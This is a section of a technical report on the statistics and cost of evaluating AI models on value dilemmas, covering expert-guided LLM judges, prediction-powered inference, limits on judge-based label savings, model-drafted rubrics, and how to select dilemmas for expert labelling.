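Goldfarb and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in the method, built automated judges that don't need a separate rubric for each question. Senior experts in various fields explained how they assess AI answers, over several hundred hours of interviews. The team turned the explanations into written standards, other experts labelled examples, and the developers adjusted a judge until it reproduced the labels.

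The first application was news reporting. The final test used only about 150 cited sources and 160 answers that the developers had not used to adjust the judge. Two experts labelled each item. The judge's F1 was 0.81 for sorting sources into six types, 0.97 for recognizing state-controlled outlets and 0.86 for deciding whether an answer was politically neutral. With 160 answers, the 0.86 could easily be off by 0.05 in either direction. The team also included extra examples of rare categories, so the judge may do better or worse on an ordinary mix of answers.

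For comparison, Goldfarb and colleagues had two AI coding agents build judges of source quality without expert guidance. The expert-guided judge reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts on identifying bad sources, while the agents' judges reached 0.30 and 0.03. The team concludes that encoding expert reasoning is the critical step. But the agents saw no expert labels and had only one round of revision. They also had to guess what the panel counted as a bad source, such as commercial content, so the comparison mostly shows that a model can't guess a panel's definitions.

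The expert-guided judge did much worse on whole answers, where its ratings of source quality correlated only 0.37 with the experts'. A team that wants to compare models needs scores for whole answers. The team would also have to repeat the work for value dilemmas, because the standards apply to only one field. Three hundred hours of interviews at $100 an hour would cost $30,000, as much as about 120 reviewed rubrics. In return, the judge could score dilemmas that have no rubric.

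### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

A judge that works without an expert label can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge would choose the right action on 70 of 100 two-option dilemmas. Model A is right on those 70 and 10 others, and model B is right on those 70 and 20 others. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own choice. Model A matches the judge on 90 dilemmas, including 20 on which both are wrong, while model B matches it on 80. The judge therefore ranks the worse model first. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens when the questions have two options and every tested model is right wherever the judge is.

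Prediction-powered inference corrects such errors by measuring them on a small expert-labelled sample:

estimate = λ × J_N + (E_n − λ × J_n)

where:

- J_N is the judge's average score for the model on N dilemmas that no expert has labelled.
- E_n is the experts' average score for the model on n labelled dilemmas.
- J_n is the judge's average score on those same n dilemmas.
- λ (lambda) sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

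For example, a judge passes a model on 80 percent of 900 unlabelled dilemmas. On 100 labelled ones, the judge passes it on 78 percent and the experts on 70 percent. With λ at 1, the estimate is 80 + (70 − 78), or 72 percent, and with λ at 0, it is the experts' 70 percent. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, because the judge's errors appear in both terms and cancel.

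A bad judge does add noise, so the usual practice is to choose the λ that minimizes the variance. The result is

variance = (σ² / n) × (1 − r² × N / (N + n))

Here σ² is the variance of the experts' scores across dilemmas, and r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. With expert scores alone, the variance of the estimated mean would be σ² / n. As the number of unlabelled dilemmas N grows, N / (N + n) approaches 1, so the judge can multiply the effective sample size by at most 1 / (1 − r²).

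Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the method to the difference in scores between two systems and test it on machine translation. The share of expert labels saved is then r², where r is the correlation between the experts' score differences and the judge's. A judge whose scores reflect only how hard each item is for both systems saves no labels, because subtracting one system's score from the other's removes the difficulty they share.

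When dilemmas have two options, only those on which the two models choose differently affect the gap. If the judge agrees with the expert on a fraction a of those dilemmas, and the models are about equally good, the correlation r is 2a − 1.

| Judge sides with the expert | Correlation r | Expert labels saved, at most | What 100 labels are worth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% | 104 |
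| 65% | 0.3 | 9% | 110 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 25% | 133 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 49% | 196 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 81% | 526 |

The best model in TASTE agreed with the safety researchers' labels on 60 percent of pairs, so a judge of that quality would save almost no expert labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences on 68 percent of 39,716 comparisons between models' answers, which would save about 13 percent of labels. The paper uses a trained classifier to find the comparisons on which the judge and people are likely to agree, but with value dilemmas those would probably be the easy ones.

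Disagreement among experts also limits the savings. If 80 percent of experts favor one action, a judge that always predicts the majority's choice agrees with a single expert only 80 percent of the time. That gives a correlation of 0.6, which saves at most 36 percent of the labels, and no judge that predicts from the dilemma alone could do better.

The saving in money is even smaller, because unlabelled dilemmas also cost money. In the earlier example, screening a model-written dilemma costs $25 and a reviewed rubric costs another $255, so 300 dilemmas with expert rubrics cost $84,000. Using a judge to reach the same precision would save about 5 percent at r = 0.5 and 21 percent at r = 0.7. For verdicts from a deliberating panel at $1,250 each, the saving at r = 0.7 would be about 35 percent.

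Skipping the screening would save money but make the method's correction invalid, because the labelled dilemmas must be a random sample of the same pool as the unlabelled ones. VALUEPRISM's physicians rejected more than half of the drafts they read, so combining expert labels on screened drafts with a judge's scores on unscreened ones would mix two different kinds of dilemma.

A small expert sample also makes it hard to know how good the judge is. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows how to plan the number of expert labels from the judge's correlation with the experts, but that correlation must first be estimated. A pilot with 40 labels and a measured r of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.22 to 0.70, so the judge might reduce the number of expert labels needed by anywhere from 5 percent to nearly half.

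Estimating λ from the same few labels adds noise too. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed scores, an uninformative judge always makes the estimate worse, and a weakly informative one helps only above a minimum number of labels. With plentiful unlabelled dilemmas and r = 0.2, that minimum is about 27 labels. Gao and colleagues also warn that the usual confidence interval may not be valid in small samples. They propose a permutation test instead, but it assumes the score differences are symmetric around their average.

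Other corrections exist, but none is always best. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with a method called DSL on real expert annotations. DSL usually used the expert labels more efficiently, but on one misinformation dataset it did worse than using the expert labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for how often the judge passes good answers and fails bad ones. This correction does better than expert labels alone only for some combinations of those two rates.

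### When the judge is no better than the model

The strongest models are the hardest to judge because no better model is available to judge them. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the experts no more often than the tested model succeeds, using it can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 dilemmas. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 80 percent of the time, but it provides no information and saves no labels. A much better judge would reject all 20 wrong answers. If it still agrees with the experts only 80 percent of the time, it must also reject 20 of the right answers. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the experts' is then 0.375, so each expert label is as informative as 1.6 labels without the judge. At other success rates, this figure can get closer to 2 but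 can't exceed it.

The proof assumes that answers are scored as right or wrong, that the experts label a random sample, and that the judge agrees with them at least half the time. It covers every correction method that is right on average and uses only the scores, without modelling how they depend on the content of each question. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities instead of a yes or no. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could save up to three quarters of the labels.

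The experiments mostly found smaller savings than the limit allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, right-or-wrong judging doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects helped little. With Claude judging GPT-4, the value more than doubled in only six subjects. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the models used.

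The limit applies well to verdicts on value dilemmas, because judging a verdict is the same task as giving one. A judge has to identify the action the experts would prefer before it can check whether another model chose it. Rubrics are different, because checking whether an answer mentions the other patients is much easier than thinking to mention them. A judge could therefore be much better at applying rubrics than the tested model is at satisfying them. But most of the money has already been spent by then, because an expert had to write the rubric.

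### Drafts for experts to edit

If a model can write most of a rubric, experts might only need to correct it. Zhu and Lazar provide the best evidence that it can. In their test, rubrics written by frontier models covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' content.

The models also added considerations that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar compared rubrics by 11 models with the philosophers' rubrics on 100 *MoReBench* dilemmas. They chose the dilemmas where the philosophers' rubrics seemed to contain the most considerations that the models had missed. They counted a consideration as unique only if both a measure of text similarity and a judge, GPT-5.4, found no match in the other rubric. On average, a model's rubric contained about five considerations per dilemma that the philosopher's lacked, and missed about two of the philosopher's. In total, the models had 2.26 times as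 many unique considerations as the philosophers.

Almost half of the additions, 2,559 out of 5,748, concern practical wisdom or framing, and many of these are advice on how to reason, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Excluding that category on both sides lowers the ratio to about 1.6. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that people may dispute whether such items are moral considerations. But the models also raised deception or manipulation 185 times where the philosophers hadn't, while the reverse happened 23 times. The philosophers more often noticed general duties and effects on careers and institutions. So an expert who edits a draft should probably look hardest for consequences specific to the case.

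Zhu and Lazar infer that language models are much better at moral reasoning than *MoReBench* suggested, and that the philosophers' rubrics often failed to credit good answers. When a philosopher and a model wrote criteria that made much the same point, answers met the philosopher's 81 percent of the time and the model's 89 percent. Zhu and Lazar attribute the gap to extra conditions in the philosophers' wording, such as requiring a solution to be "suitable and humane".

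Most of this evidence depends on other models' judgments. GPT-oss-120b judged whether a rubric captured a philosopher's point, while GPT-5.4 matched criteria and proposed the rewrites that raised scores by 18.4 points. GPT-5.4 also judged the comparison in which it had the highest ratio of unique considerations of any model, 4.4 to 1. The text-similarity check and a review of the rewrites by Gemini 3.1 Pro reduce this problem, but a sample marked by philosophers would be more convincing.

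The rewritten rubrics also separate models less well. The range of scores fell from 11.7 points to 7.6, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, came within a point of GPT-5.4. The old range may have reflected unfair wording, but when almost every model scores about 90, a test needs more dilemmas to tell models apart.

If editing a draft took one hour instead of the two needed to write a rubric, and the second expert's review still took an hour, pay per dilemma would fall from $255 to $170. The same budget would then cover 50 percent more dilemmas, which would lower the minimum detectable effect by about 18 percent. Dropping the second expert would save more, but nobody would check for errors the editor had missed.

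Experts who review a model-written draft may anchor on it. Someone who reads 25 sensible criteria tends to check whether any are wrong, and may never notice a missing one. The draft also reflects what the model usually mentions, so a rubric that began as GPT-5.4's list may reward GPT-5.4 for mentioning the same things in its answers. Both effects would raise agreement between experts and models without improving the rubric.

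Experts could spend ten minutes listing what matters before they see the draft, a precaution that costs about $14 at $85 an hour. A team could also measure the effect by having one group write 30 rubrics from scratch and another edit drafts for the same 30 dilemmas. If the edited rubrics consistently lack something that the independent ones contain, the drafts are influencing what the experts write. The test would cost about $12,750, so it makes sense only for a large project. Zhu and Lazar recommend human supervision of model-written rubrics.

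### Choosing which dilemmas to label

Labelling only the dilemmas on which two models disagree can cut the cost of comparing them by more than two thirds, as the earlier calculation showed, but it can badly distort other results.

Suppose a team has 1,000 unlabelled dilemmas. Several models disagree on 300 of them and agree on the other 700. The team can afford 200 expert labels and uses 150 on the disputed dilemmas, because they seem more informative. If the tested model matches the experts on half of the disputed dilemmas and 90 percent of the others, its true score across all 1,000 is 78 percent, but its unweighted average on the 200 labelled dilemmas is 60 percent.

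The standard remedy, inverse propensity weighting, divides each result by the chance that the team would select that dilemma. Each disputed dilemma had a 1-in-2 chance and counts as 2, while each of the others had a 1-in-14 chance and counts as 14. This brings the estimate back to 78 percent. However, 50 labels now represent 700 dilemmas, so the overall score is less precise than if the team had chosen all 200 dilemmas at random, with a standard error of 3.2 points instead of 2.9. The best split would have been about 83 disputed dilemmas and 117 others, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

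Large weights also add noise when a team chooses which pairs of models experts should compare. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reduces this noise by adding a judge's predictions and relying on them less for pairs where the judge is inaccurate.

Weighting cannot correct for dilemmas that had no chance of selection. If models learn from similar text, they may all make the same mistake, such as telling a teenager's parents something she shared in confidence. Because their answers would agree, the dilemma would not be selected and no expert would see it. A team that selects by disagreement should therefore also choose some dilemmas at random. If the models share a mistake on 5 percent of the dilemmas they agree on, a random sample of 50 from that group has a 92 percent chance of including at least one of these mistakes.
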